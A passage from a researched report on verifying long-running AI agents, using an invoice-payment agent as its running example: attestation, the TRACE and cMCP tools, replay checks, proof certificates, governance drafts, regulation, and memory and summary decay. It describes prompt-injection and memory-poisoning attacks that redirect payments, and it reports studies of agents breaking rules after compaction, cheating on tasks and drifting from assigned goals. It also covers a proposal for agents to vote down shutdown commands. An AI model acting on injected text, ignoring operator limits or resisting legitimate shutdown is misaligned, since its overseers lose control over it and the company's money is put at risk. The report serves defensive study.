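Finally, the bank applies its own policy to the result. It might refuse every payment from a server that fails, or accept payments up to $500. A good result doesn't oblige the bank to accept anything. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the server, from trust, a choice the bank makes.

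Somebody also has to decide whether to approve E1, which requires reading the source code and confirming that the program with digest E1 was built from it. If the code has a bug that nobody noticed, attestation will still succeed. Each security update changes the digest, so the bank will refuse payments after an update unless somebody adds the new value to the verifier's list.

Attestation can also control the release of secrets. In one use case in RFC 9334, a manufacturer releases the key to an encrypted AI model only after a device passes attestation. The invoice company could likewise release its bank credential only to a server that reports E1. The administrator's altered program would then lack the credential it needs to pay anyone.

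### The TRACE record

A processor's report identifies software, but an auditor also needs to know which policy and tools the agent used. Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) is an open format that puts these details in one signed record. OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells software for running AI in trusted execution environments, introduced TRACE in June 2026 and in August gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects.

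PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the specification's page in a directory of Python software, includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. The invoice agent's record would have these fields:

| Field | Entry for the invoice agent | Existing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's SPIFFE name | SPIFFE |
| Model | Supplier, name, version and a digest of the weights | AIBOM, an inventory of a model's components |
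| Runtime | Type of processor and measurement of the loaded software | RATS |
| Policy | D1, version 1, "enforce" | None listed |
| Data class | "Confidential" | None listed |
| Tool transcript | Digest of the call log and number of calls | MCP, or A2A for messages between agents |
| Build provenance | Who built the program, and its digest | SLSA |
| Appraisal | "Affirming", with the verifier's address | EAR |
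| Transparency | Address of the record's entry in a public log | SCITT |
| Key | Public key tied to the record | None listed |

A digest of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, identifies one exact version of the model. The whole record uses the Entity Attestation Token, an IETF format for signed claims. Reusing standards is sensible because the bank may already have software that checks SPIFFE names or processor reports.

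The PyPI description calls each field independently verifiable, which is too strong. The processor signs the runtime measurement, but "confidential" is a label that somebody chose. The sample record also includes a weights digest for one of Anthropic's Claude models, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic doesn't publish those weights. The sample's issue time is in June 2025, a year before its log entry, so a verifier that checked the time would reject it. The specification was still a draft in June 2026, and its developers warned that they might make incompatible changes before version 1.0.

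### Confidential MCP

The first implementation of TRACE is Confidential MCP (cMCP), an open-source gateway that checks an agent's tool calls inside a trusted execution environment. According to the project's documentation, AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, the gateway adds a digest of its code, Cedar rules and settings to the processor's report before it accepts any calls. It then allows, refuses or partly blanks out each call, and adds the decision to a hash chain. At the end of a session, it signs a TRACE record with a key that stays inside the environment.

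Suppose someone changes the $5,000 limit to $50,000 on day 30. The gateway produces a new report whenever it reloads its rules, so the report for the altered policy would contain a different digest. A verifier that expects D1 would reject that report.

OPAQUE's chief executive claims that companies can use TRACE to "prove what they actually did", meaning what their agents did. Siddique (2026), who leads TRACE at OPAQUE, claims less in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*. He writes that a record currently covers which tools the agent called through the gateway, what the policy decided for each call, and which policy was loaded. The tool's own server is outside the protected environment, so a record of the payment to the thief would show that the gateway allowed a call to the bank, but not that the bank sent the money. Like any receipt, it would also miss payments that bypass the gateway.

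Several settings also affect what a record is worth:

- In "advisory" mode, the gateway logs a forbidden call and lets it through. In "silent" mode, it doesn't even log the refusal. The default is to block forbidden calls, but the sample configuration for new users chooses advisory mode.
- Developers can run the gateway without special hardware. It still signs its records, but no processor vouches for them.
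- The gateway normally produces one record per session. If the invoice agent's 90 days were a single session, the bank would get one record for all 18,000 calls, after the last payment. The company can choose a record for every call instead.
- A hardware report counts as fresh for 24 hours by default, so one report could cover a full day's 200 calls.

The bank should therefore check the mode, the type of processor and the age of the report as well as the signature. A record with a valid signature and the right policy digest can still come from a gateway that blocked nothing.

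Siddique says the project's verifier has successfully checked genuine reports from an AMD-based server in Microsoft's cloud and an Intel-based one in Google's. The project ran these tests itself, and they show that the verifier can handle real reports, but not that the gateway withstands attack.

Other support for TRACE is also weak evidence of its security. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, back the specification, but AMD and Intel sell the processors it relies on. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software library in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same library many times, so the number of companies using it could be far smaller. The Linux Foundation provides neutral governance, which is different from a security review. OPAQUE announced that the Coalition for Secure AI,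 an industry group, would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

A talk at the conference where OPAQUE introduced TRACE gave a more sober view. Its slides, *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), state that hardware-backed proof of an agent's identity doesn't exist at scale and that nothing in MCP ties a tool call to hardware attestation.

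Support for graphics processors is also unclear, which matters because large models normally run on them. PyPI lists Nvidia's H100 as a supported platform for TRACE and cMCP, but AgenTrust lists graphics processor support as planned for a later version of cMCP. Siddique, writing in July 2026, also describes this support as still to come.

### Models on someone else's servers

The invoice agent probably uses a model that runs on its supplier's servers. The company can attest its own enforcement point and the agent's program, and record what it sent to the model and what came back. But it can't measure a model on a machine it doesn't control. The supplier may publish a model card, a document describing the model's training and intended use. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that a model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches the description.

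To close this gap, the supplier would have to run the model in a trusted execution environment and send the company a report from the supplier's processors. Zhou says most deployments of models as online services lack the necessary hardware.

If the supplier did send such a report, the company could learn when the model changed. A new version on day 40 would have a different digest, and the manager could stop payments until somebody had repeated the tests. Without the weights, she still couldn't check that the digest belonged to the model the supplier had described.

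A matching digest doesn't show how the model will behave. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential confirming what an agent is can't guarantee its behaviour, because the same weights can produce different outputs even from the same input. A model that was backdoored before its reference digest was recorded would also pass the check.

Attesting the enforcement point also doesn't distinguish the three versions of the Harbour Paper payment, because the manager's original four lines allow all of them. A measurement describes software when it was loaded, so it doesn't cover what the agent later reads and remembers.

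### Physical attacks on processors

Remote attestation fails if an attacker steals the key that signs the processor's reports. The attacker could then run the altered enforcement point but sign a report containing E1, the digest of the approved one. The bank's verifier would accept the report because the signature and digest would both be correct.

TEE.fail, an attack researchers published in 2025, showed that such theft is possible. According to Siddique, it extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker needed physical possession of the machine. Siddique says attestation is designed to protect against a remote attacker or a dishonest administrator, so this attack is outside its scope.

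OPAQUE's August 2026 announcement included statements from executives at AMD and Intel. The AMD executive said the company's technology keeps data and models "protected in use", and the Intel executive said hardware attestation makes cryptographic evidence possible at scale. Neither executive mentioned physical attacks.

How much this matters depends on who owns the server. If the invoice company keeps the server in its own office, the staff whose honesty the bank wants to check have physical possession of it. Renting a server from a large cloud provider is safer because the company's staff can't touch it. But the bank then has to trust the provider's staff, and it needs evidence that the server is in the provider's data centre, which a measurement of the software doesn't provide.

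### Running the model again

To test whether the expected model produced an output, an auditor can run that model again on the recorded input, without special hardware. Zhou proposes this replay check for models that run as online services. The company records the input, the model's version, its settings and the seed, a number that fixes random choices. The auditor repeats the call with the same values and compares the two outputs.

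Rerunning a model to check an output works only if the model gives nearly the same output each time. Zhou made 15,120 comparisons of outputs from nine models and seven providers, scoring the similarity of their characters from 0 to 1. Repeated runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987, Claude Sonnet 0.823, DeepSeek 0.225 and Kimi K2.5 0.169. Outputs from different providers' models scored 0.114 on average. An auditor could easily distinguish a rerun of Haiku from another model's output, but a rerun of Kimi K2.5 differs from the original almost as much as another model's output would.

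The auditor also has to choose a passing score. Zhou suggests 0.98 for computer code and 0.10 for prose, because a model may phrase the same answer in several ways. The average for different providers is 0.114, slightly above the prose threshold, so a substitute with that score would pass as prose, although Zhou describes the average as well below both thresholds. For code, similarity tends to be either above 0.95 or below 0.5, even when the same model wrote both versions. Zhou found that no single threshold gave both few false alarms and good detection, so he uses four measures of similarity and flags an output that fails any of them. This should catch more substitutions, but it can also raise more false alarms.

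For the invoice agent, it would make more sense to ignore the prose and compare only the payment calls, because the account number and amount can be checked for an exact match between the two runs.

Zhou also calculates how much a series of successful checks can prove. If a substitute model gives a noticeably different output on a share ε of inputs, its chance of passing n independent checks is (1 − ε)^n. An auditor who wants 99% confidence sets this chance to 1% and solves for ε:

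```
ε = 1 - 0.01^(1/n)
```

If each invoice counts as one input, the results for the agent's 1,800 invoices are:

| Successful checks | Largest share that could still differ | Invoices out of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.9% | 664 |
| 50 | 8.8% | 158 |
| 200 | 2.3% | 41 |
| 500 | 0.9% | 16 |

The auditor would need about 8,300 random checks, more than four times the number of invoices, to reduce the last column to a single invoice. Random checks can therefore reveal that somebody replaced the model for most of the 90 days, but they are a poor way to find one theft. In a dispute about invoice 417, the auditor should rerun that invoice.

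If the rerun produces the thief's account number again, the expected model probably ran on day 12, and either the hidden sentence changed its output or it has a backdoor. If the rerun produces Harbour Paper's usual account number, somebody may have substituted another model, or the model's output may vary between runs. The auditor can repeat the call several times to see how much the output varies.

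A replay costs about as much as the original call, so rerunning all 18,000 would roughly double the company's bill for the model. The auditor also sees the invoices. And the supplier has to keep the old model available, which is a problem if it replaced that model on day 40 and the audit takes place on day 90.

The recorded input has to be genuine too. Zhou's design has the sender sign each input, so a compromised agent can't substitute a harmless one. With several agents, a weak point early in the chain affects everything after it. If the reader agent uses a model that nobody can replay, rerunning the invoice agent shows only that it correctly handled the account number it received. Zhou therefore recommends using the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain.

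### Proving a computation or a rule

The operator can attach a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output, and an auditor can check the proof without rerunning the model. With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor can confirm this without seeing private data, such as the text of the invoice.

Proving a full run of a model takes about 120 seconds per interaction, according to Zhou, and larger models need more computation. At that speed, proving all 18,000 calls would take 25 days of continuous computing. Proving only one call for each of the day's 20 invoices would take 40 minutes a day, which a company could manage if each payment can wait two minutes. But the proof would show only that the right model ran, and that model may still have followed the thief's hidden sentence.

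*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes proving that an action follows a rule, regardless of which model chose the action. The method turns the rule into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. It tests whether two numbers are equal by squaring their difference. It adds the results of two conditions to require both, and multiplies them to accept either. A limit on an amount gives 0 if the amount is within the limit and 1 otherwise.

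Suppose the supplier list has just two accounts, number 31 for Harbour Paper and number 44 for another supplier. The manager's rules about accounts and approval then become:

```
(a - 31)^2 × (a - 44)^2  +  r × (p - 1)^2
```

Here `a` is the account that receives the money, `r` is 0 for amounts up to $5,000 and 1 above that, and `p` is 1 if a person approved the payment and 0 if not. If the thief's account is number 29, four payments give these results:

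| Payment | Result | Follows the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| $4,800 to account 31, no approval | 0 + 0 = 0 | Yes |
| $4,800 to account 29, no approval | 900 + 0 = 900 | No |
| $9,600 to account 31, no approval | 0 + 1 = 1 | No |
| $9,600 to account 31, approved | 0 + 0 = 0 | Yes |

Because no part of the sum can be negative, a failure in one part can't cancel out a failure in another.

The agent, or a program that works for it, then creates a short proof that the result is zero. It sends the bank a certificate containing the proof, the payment, an identifier for the rule, any public facts, and the identifiers of the approved checking key and proof settings. The bank checks the certificate before paying and refuses the payment if the proof fails. The bank doesn't need to trust the agent or inspect its internal workings.

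The company could keep its supplier list private and prove only that the account is on it. The public part of the certificate should then include a digest of the list that the company has signed. Otherwise, a misled agent could invent a list containing the thief's account and produce a valid proof about that list.

Gabbay's method also handles rules that build on earlier steps. In one example, a certificate that 2² is 4 must include the steps showing that 2⁰ is 1 and 2¹ is 2, and it fails if a step is missing, even though the answer is right. The company could use the same structure to keep a running total of the payments on each invoice. The second $4,800 payment would then bring the total to $9,600 and need a person's approval, provided the list of earlier payments was complete.

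Gabbay proves that the translation from logic to arithmetic is correct, but work to turn it into a practical proof system is still in progress. Gabbay also leaves measuring proof times to future work, so it is not yet known whether the proofs would be fast enough for 20 invoices a day. As with other proof systems, a false statement has a small chance of passing, which designers can make negligible by choosing suitable settings.

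As Gabbay acknowledges, a valid certificate doesn't show that the policy is wise or that the program translating it has no bugs. It also doesn't show that the facts are true, so the proof should require the approver's signature before `p` can be 1.

The bank could check the manager's four lines with much less computation by running the Cedar rule itself on signed facts, which takes microseconds. A certificate of validity is mainly worth the extra work when the company can't show the bank those facts, for example because its supplier list is confidential.

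## Who issues, checks and requires attestations

The bank can use a processor's report to identify the program running on the invoice company's server, but the report helps only if somebody has approved that program and the bank rejects any other. Attestation therefore needs institutions as well as cryptography: issuers with the authority to sign, a published list of approved values, verifiers independent of the company, and a relying party that will refuse an agent whose evidence fails.

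### The institutions behind a signature

The finance manager can set a payment limit on her own authority, but the bank would want an outside issuer to confirm that the company supervises its agents properly. The company usually chooses and pays that issuer, which gives the issuer a reason to be lenient.

An outside issuer also needs a test to apply. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, told NIST that the lack of standardised testing is a significant barrier to adopting agents. Wallsten and Lam summarise a comment from Princeton researchers, who argue that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. Over the invoice agent's 18,000 calls, 99.9% reliability would mean at most 18 failures, and 99.999% would mean fewer than one. Two issuers could test the same agent and sign opposite conclusions until they agree on what counts as a failure.

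Somebody also has to publish the digest of each approved program and withdraw it if the program is found to be unsafe. Suppose that on day 60 the engineer who built the enforcement point finds a flaw in the approved version and releases a corrected one. If he withdraws the old digest at once, the bank stops all payments until the company installs the update, but if he waits a week, the bank pays about 140 invoices relying on a program with a known flaw. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked NIST for a shared database of AI vulnerabilities, modelled on CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Verifiers could use such a database to decide when to stop accepting a digest.

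The verifier must be outside the company's control. Otherwise, an administrator who installs an altered enforcement point could also add its digest to the approved list.

The bank may be reluctant to refuse payments, because it earns fees on them and a refusal angers a customer whose only fault may be a late update. But if the bank pays regardless, the company loses nothing by running an unapproved program. A contract could give the bank a reason to refuse by making it bear the loss from any payment it accepted without valid evidence.

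### Two proposed arrangements

Two drafts submitted to the IETF propose institutions to do this work. *AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026), which Hillier wrote for his company, Certisyn, would have outside assessors vouch for a whole organisation. *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) would create regional authorities to certify each agent and supervise it according to its risk.

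Both are individual drafts, which the IETF does not endorse. Certisyn's draft, last revised in August 2026, stays active until 13 February 2027 unless Hillier replaces it sooner. Aylward's draft was due to expire on 30 July 2026, and no later revision seems to have followed. The IETF lists the draft that preceded it, Aylward's *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (2025), as expired and archived.

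| | Certisyn draft | AIGA draft |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An organisation's governance of all its AI systems | One agent |
| Issuer | An outside assessor | A regional authority |
| Evidence | Policies, logs and reviews covering at least three months | Software or hardware attestation, every five minutes for a medium-risk agent |
| Result | An entry in a public registry | A certificate and a short-lived token |
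| If the evidence fails | The assessor may revoke the entry | Cloud and internet providers cut the agent off |

Certisyn's assessor would compare the company's claims with evidence in eight areas, including its inventory of AI systems, access control, logging and incident response. In each area, the company would receive one of three levels. "Documented" means it has written policies and a named owner, "Operational" means it applies them, and "Adversarial-ready" means they hold up under attack. The overall level is the lowest of the eight "unless otherwise asserted", and the draft sets no conditions for that exception.

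The draft's introduction describes a monthly record, but the evidence must cover at least three consecutive months for the lowest level, six for the middle one and twelve for the highest. An assessor could reconcile these by issuing a new record each month that covers the months before it. On day 1, though, the bank's copy would cover a period before the invoice agent existed. If the model changed on day 40, the assessor might have to update the record. But the record would describe how the company governs its AI systems, so the bank couldn't use it to find the payment to the thief.

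The assessor must disclose conflicts of interest and may not also build or run the AI systems it assesses. A "protocol operator", which the draft doesn't name, appoints the assessors. In a company profile published by HOL, an organisation with subcommittees on agent identity and registries, Certisyn says it publishes the keys, log and registry for its own seals. If Certisyn is also the protocol operator, one company would write the standard, choose the assessors and keep the authoritative list of results. But the draft requires a hash of each record on a public ledger, so Certisyn couldn't secretly rewrite old records.

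Hillier calls the results "independently reconstructable" because the same claims and evidence must always produce the same record. But the draft leaves out the scoring method, so an outsider with all the evidence couldn't repeat the assessment from the draft alone. Assessors also don't have to revoke a record, even if the company falsified its evidence, and revoking it would mean admitting they had been fooled.

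Aylward sorts agents into five tiers, from T0 for chatbots to T4 for weaponised systems. The invoice agent would probably be in T2 with trading bots. It would need certified hardware or a trusted execution environment, and it would send the authority fresh evidence every five minutes in return for a short-lived token. The bank would have to check the token's signature, issuer and expiry, check whether the authority had revoked the agent's certificate, and enforce any limits in the token or certificate. Hillier's draft gives the bank no comparable duties.

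The authority also approves actions. One of Aylward's sample rules allows payments up to $1,000 and sends larger ones to a review board. Under this rule, both halves of the split $9,600 payment would wait for a person to review them, but ten payments of $960 would still go through.

Every 15 minutes, the authority would publish a list of agents that had failed. Cloud providers would then deny them service, and internet providers would block their traffic. Aylward reports no agreement with any provider. Internet providers block network addresses, so they may also block other companies' programs that share the invoice agent's address.

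One authority would therefore issue certificates, check evidence, approve actions and list agents for blocking. An intruder who took it over could cut off honest companies. Aylward would require at least two regions to agree on high-risk approvals and would let operators appeal to an independent board. In the two highest tiers, an operator's agents could also reject a suspicious command, such as one to shut down a hospital's systems, if more than 75% of them voted to do so. They would then enter a restricted mode and alert human reviewers. However, if the agents all ran the same compromised model, they could reject a legitimate shutdown.

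Aylward accepts that ungoverned agents are cheaper to run, but expects cheaper insurance, limited liability and access to major customers to make certification worthwhile. Insurers, legislators and customers would have to offer those benefits first.

### What law and official standards require

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the article sets minimum contents, including the time of each use and the people who verified the results. It doesn't require anyone to sign, hash or chain the logs, so a text file that an administrator could edit would apparently satisfy it.

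Providers must keep logs that are under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. If this applied to the invoice agent, its provider would have to keep the record of day 12 well past the end of the 90-day job.

Neither duty applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging among the postponed duties. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

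Stand-alone high-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Paying suppliers doesn't resemble any of these, so the rules probably wouldn't apply to the invoice agent. An agent that screened job applicants for the same company would probably be covered.

In the United States, NIST's work on agents is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige companies to produce signed evidence. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, prioritizes industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST recommends short-lived credentials, which are usually signed, but they don't show what the agent did.

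Some other governments are starting with identity too. Estonia plans to give AI agents digital identities, and China has announced a national standard with a single identity framework for all agents, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*.

### Extending old frameworks or adding new layers

Most commenters want NIST to extend its existing frameworks. Wallsten and Lam call this the most common position and count Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology among its supporters. These commenters want NIST to write overlays for documents such as SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An overlay adapts a general catalogue to one kind of system. For agents, it might turn a general control on audit records into a list of what to log for each tool call. A company that already follows the catalogue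 could then add to its existing controls instead of starting again. NIST could also include signed receipts in an overlay.

Companies that sell identity and attestation products more often propose new layers. GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, suggested to NIST an agent naming service based on those addresses. The identity company Proof has launched x401, a protocol that lets a bank or shop ask for proof of who authorised an agent. The American Arbitration Association and its partners have introduced the Legal Context Protocol, which records the terms of an agent's transaction and how the parties will settle disputes. Biometric Update's descriptions come mainly from the organisations' own announcements, so they are evidence of what the designers intend, not of how well the protocols work.

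The case for new layers is stronger when agents from several organisations work together. In a comment below NIST's August blog post, a developer from the company Hushmesh argues that an agent inherits the weaknesses of whoever operates it, including the operator's staff and key management. If the invoice agent relies on a supplier's agent, which relies on a delivery company's agent, the bank has to trust all three operators without being able to inspect them. Hushmesh therefore wants a new foundation to make those dependencies verifiable. Hillier separately complains that the NIST and ISO frameworks describe good governance but don't produce a record that an outsider can check.

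NIST replies that existing standards need to evolve but already provide the essentials, and that many current problems come from companies ignoring them. The two positions are partly compatible, since Proof and the Arbitration Association both designed their protocols to work alongside others, and NIST points to newer specifications that build on OAuth.

### Cost and competition

Wallsten and Lam, of the Technology Policy Institute, warn that any identity architecture NIST chooses will become the default that other firms have to build against. The standard could then become a barrier to entry and give the firm behind the winning design a lasting advantage. They doubt that making the standard voluntary would prevent this, because courts could use it to judge negligence, government buyers could require it, and insurers could consider it when they set their terms. The Digital Chamber, a blockchain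 trade association, has likewise told its members that rules on agents' identity and authority will shape the systems they are building now.

A patent could add to that advantage. In September 2026, Certisyn (2026) notified the IETF of a provisional US patent application related to the attestation record in Hillier's draft. Certisyn hasn't set licence terms, and its options range from requiring no licence to charging a royalty on reasonable terms. The Arbitration Association, by contrast, published its protocol under an open-source licence.

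Wallsten and Lam also point out that the commenters include model developers, cloud platforms, identity vendors and makers of monitoring tools, and that no layer is so concentrated that one firm could dictate the framework. This makes it harder for a single firm to capture the process, but one design could still become dominant after NIST chose it.

CCIA proposes defining the required safety outcomes and letting companies decide how to achieve them. For example, a rule could require the invoice company to prove which account it paid, using either the bank's signed receipts or records from attested hardware. This leaves room for competitors, but the bank would have to evaluate each customer's method, whereas its software could check a common format automatically. CCIA doesn't follow this principle consistently, since it also says trusted execution environments should enforce technical limits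 on agents.

Small developers worry they can't afford what large companies propose. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST not to assume everyone has the capacity of a giant cloud company. According to Wallsten and Lam, ACT was the only commenter to raise the effect on competition directly. moto-westai's *Writing to NIST* (2026), a post by a small developer of AI systems that run on customers' own machines, describes customers without large security budgets. It adds that military, healthcare and infrastructure customers can't send data to cloud identity services, so authorisation has to work on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection.

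Both IETF drafts would cause problems for such firms. Certisyn's draft doesn't recognise partial conformance, so a firm with three employees would need evidence in all eight areas. Under AIGA, a T2 agent can work offline for only an hour. T4 agents need an air gap but aren't allowed to operate offline, which seems contradictory unless the authority has a server inside the isolated network.

Requirements that rise with risk would reduce the burden on small firms. Aylward's two lowest tiers need only software attestation and can work offline indefinitely. CCIA wants the US government to support open-source evaluation tools that smaller firms could use, and cites Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, as a model. The cryptography costs little, but small firms would probably struggle to pay an outside assessor and the staff needed to gather evidence, update approved values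 and resolve payments that the bank has refused.

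## Memory, drift and expired authority in long-running agents

Most of the checks a bank can make describe the invoice agent at one moment, but the agent keeps paying invoices for 90 days. Suppose each invoice has a 0.1% chance of misdirecting the agent, through a hidden sentence or just a confusing layout. The figure is invented. If every invoice carries this risk independently of the others, the chance of at least one misdirected payment grows like this:

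```
After 1 day    (20 invoices):     1 - 0.999^20    =  2.0%
After 30 days  (600 invoices):    1 - 0.999^600   = 45.1%
After 90 days  (1,800 invoices):  1 - 0.999^1800  = 83.5%
```

An engineer who tested the agent on one day's invoices would probably see no failure at all.

Real risks aren't independent. A wording that fools the model once will often fool it again, so a thief who finds one can reuse it. In an extreme case, the 1,800 invoices might fall into 100 groups of 18, where either all the invoices in a group misdirect the agent or none do. With a 0.1% risk per group, the chance of any misdirected payment falls to 9.5%, but one bad group misdirects 18 payments. The average is still 1.8 misdirected payments. Risks can also be linked across companies. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, a comment from the Future of Life Institute, warns that agents sharing one model can fail together.

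The risk can also change during the run. If it rises to 0.5% after day 45 because the agent has saved a false note or its supplier has replaced the model, the chance of at least one misdirected payment exceeds 99%.

### What changes after approval

On day 1, the company approves an agent with an empty memory, a particular model, a list of tools and a signed policy. Any of these can be different by day 60:

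| What changes | Example | What the signed configuration from day 1 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | On day 12, the agent saves a new account number for Harbour Paper | Nothing |
| Summary of earlier work | On day 20, a summary leaves out the $5,000 rule | Nothing |
| Model version | On day 40, the supplier replaces the model | Nothing, unless the supplier reports the change |
| Remote tool | On day 50, a look-up service starts returning wrong account numbers | Nothing, if the tool's description stays the same |
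| Operator's policy | On day 55, the manager lowers the limit to $3,000 | A mismatch, until the company installs the new signed version |

Anthropic points out that a tool installed on the company's own machine stays at the version somebody inspected, which makes a change on day 50 much less likely. Memory and summaries are harder to keep fixed because the agent rewrites them as part of its ordinary work.

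### Poisoned memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions in a file or database outside the model. When a new job starts, the surrounding program looks up notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's prompt. Memory poisoning means getting a false note into this store. On day 12, for example, the invoice agent might read the thief's invoice and save the note "Harbour Paper now uses the account ending 2291". On day 60, a genuine invoice arrives from Harbour Paper with no hidden text. The agent looks up its note and fills in the thief's account number.

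A filter that scans incoming documents can't catch this on day 60, because the document is clean. In its comment to NIST, Anthropic says that the defences were applied at the wrong moment and that the later action looks like normal reasoning from trusted context. It adds that agents can corrupt their own memory without an attacker, by saving a mistaken inference or an outdated fact and treating it as settled. Anthropic based this on its own research and simulated attacks, not on observed incidents.

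In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested each stage of such an attack on assistants with persistent memory: storing a false memory from outside material such as a document or web page, retrieving it later, and acting on it. GPT-5.5 stored the false memories in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. Once an assistant had retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker intended in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. The attack's overall success rate also depends on how often the assistant retrieves the memory. The false memories were about the user, so the rates might be higher or lower for a false note about a supplier.

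*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports a lower average success rate, 50.46%, for six classes of memory attack on two agents. Agents that read and wrote memory more aggressively were easier to poison, and existing defences against prompt injection protected them only partially. One reason is that the agents retrieved entries without checking where they came from. A newer benchmark, *MemoryDojo* (2026), runs an agent through a series of sessions, each starting with the memory left by the last. This is closer to how the invoice agent works, because a false note can affect several later jobs.

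If the enforcement point compares account numbers with the supplier list, it will refuse the payment on day 60 just as it would have on day 12. But this check won't protect against a note like "Harbour Paper's invoices don't need matching with a purchase order" unless the company has written a rule requiring the match.

### Instructions lost in summaries

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long conversation nears the limit, the surrounding program usually has a model summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. A summary might list every unpaid invoice but leave out the rule "pay only suppliers on the approved list", and the agent can then carry on working without it.

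Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often this leads to a violation. Each test gave an agent a rule, then a long stretch of ordinary work, then a request that would break the rule. Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models. With the whole conversation in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of cases. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1.

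Violations rose most for rules like the finance manager's, by 43 percentage points for a $100 spending limit and by 50 points on average for rules specific to one organisation. They rose by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database, because models tend to refuse requests that break these norms anyway. A test that used only obviously dangerous requests would therefore miss most of the problem.

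The violation rate depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds standing instructions that many programs exclude from summarization. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in an ordinary user instruction and by 45 when it was in a memory entry.

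Chen's setup forced short summaries, which are more likely to lose a rule. When Chen varied the length, violations fell from 28% with 15-word summaries to 7% with 300-word ones. The tools were simulated, and each model's rate comes from only 27 cases.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more realistic work, which was to rebuild existing software over several hours. The task came with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so a rule that disappeared rarely came back. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the invoice agent compacted its context once a day, it would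 do so 90 times, far more than in most of these runs.

They also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and agents, which contained 269 instructions. Summaries dropped 19% of the instructions overall. They dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. "Pay invoice 417" is like the first kind, and "pay only listed suppliers" is like the second. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include the prohibitions.

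A lost rule isn't always the cause of a violation. In the software tasks, agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so forgetting the rules can't explain why they began. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether losing the rules causes violations. The researchers ran five models through 1,800 simulated tasks with no attacker, varying whether the agent was under pressure, whether its summary contained the rules and whether a forbidden action was available. In one comparison, agents whose summaries kept the rules never broke them, while agents whose summaries omitted the rules broke them in 87% of runs. The researchers removed the rules on purpose, so the 87% doesn't measure how often ordinary summaries lose them.

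Agents committed no violations when no forbidden action was available, even when the rules were missing. This supports enforcing the manager's limits outside the model, where summarization can't delete them.

### Drift from the assigned goal

An agent can also drift from its goal while its instructions are still in view. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this goal drift in a simulated investment fund. They told an agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, then showed it news and e-mails that favoured the other goal. They ran 20 random variations of each test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

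With a plain instruction to maximise profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift in every model. All four models drifted to some degree, though the best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting.

In the same simulation, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found essentially no drift over 30 steps in newer models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. In a further test, each model took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

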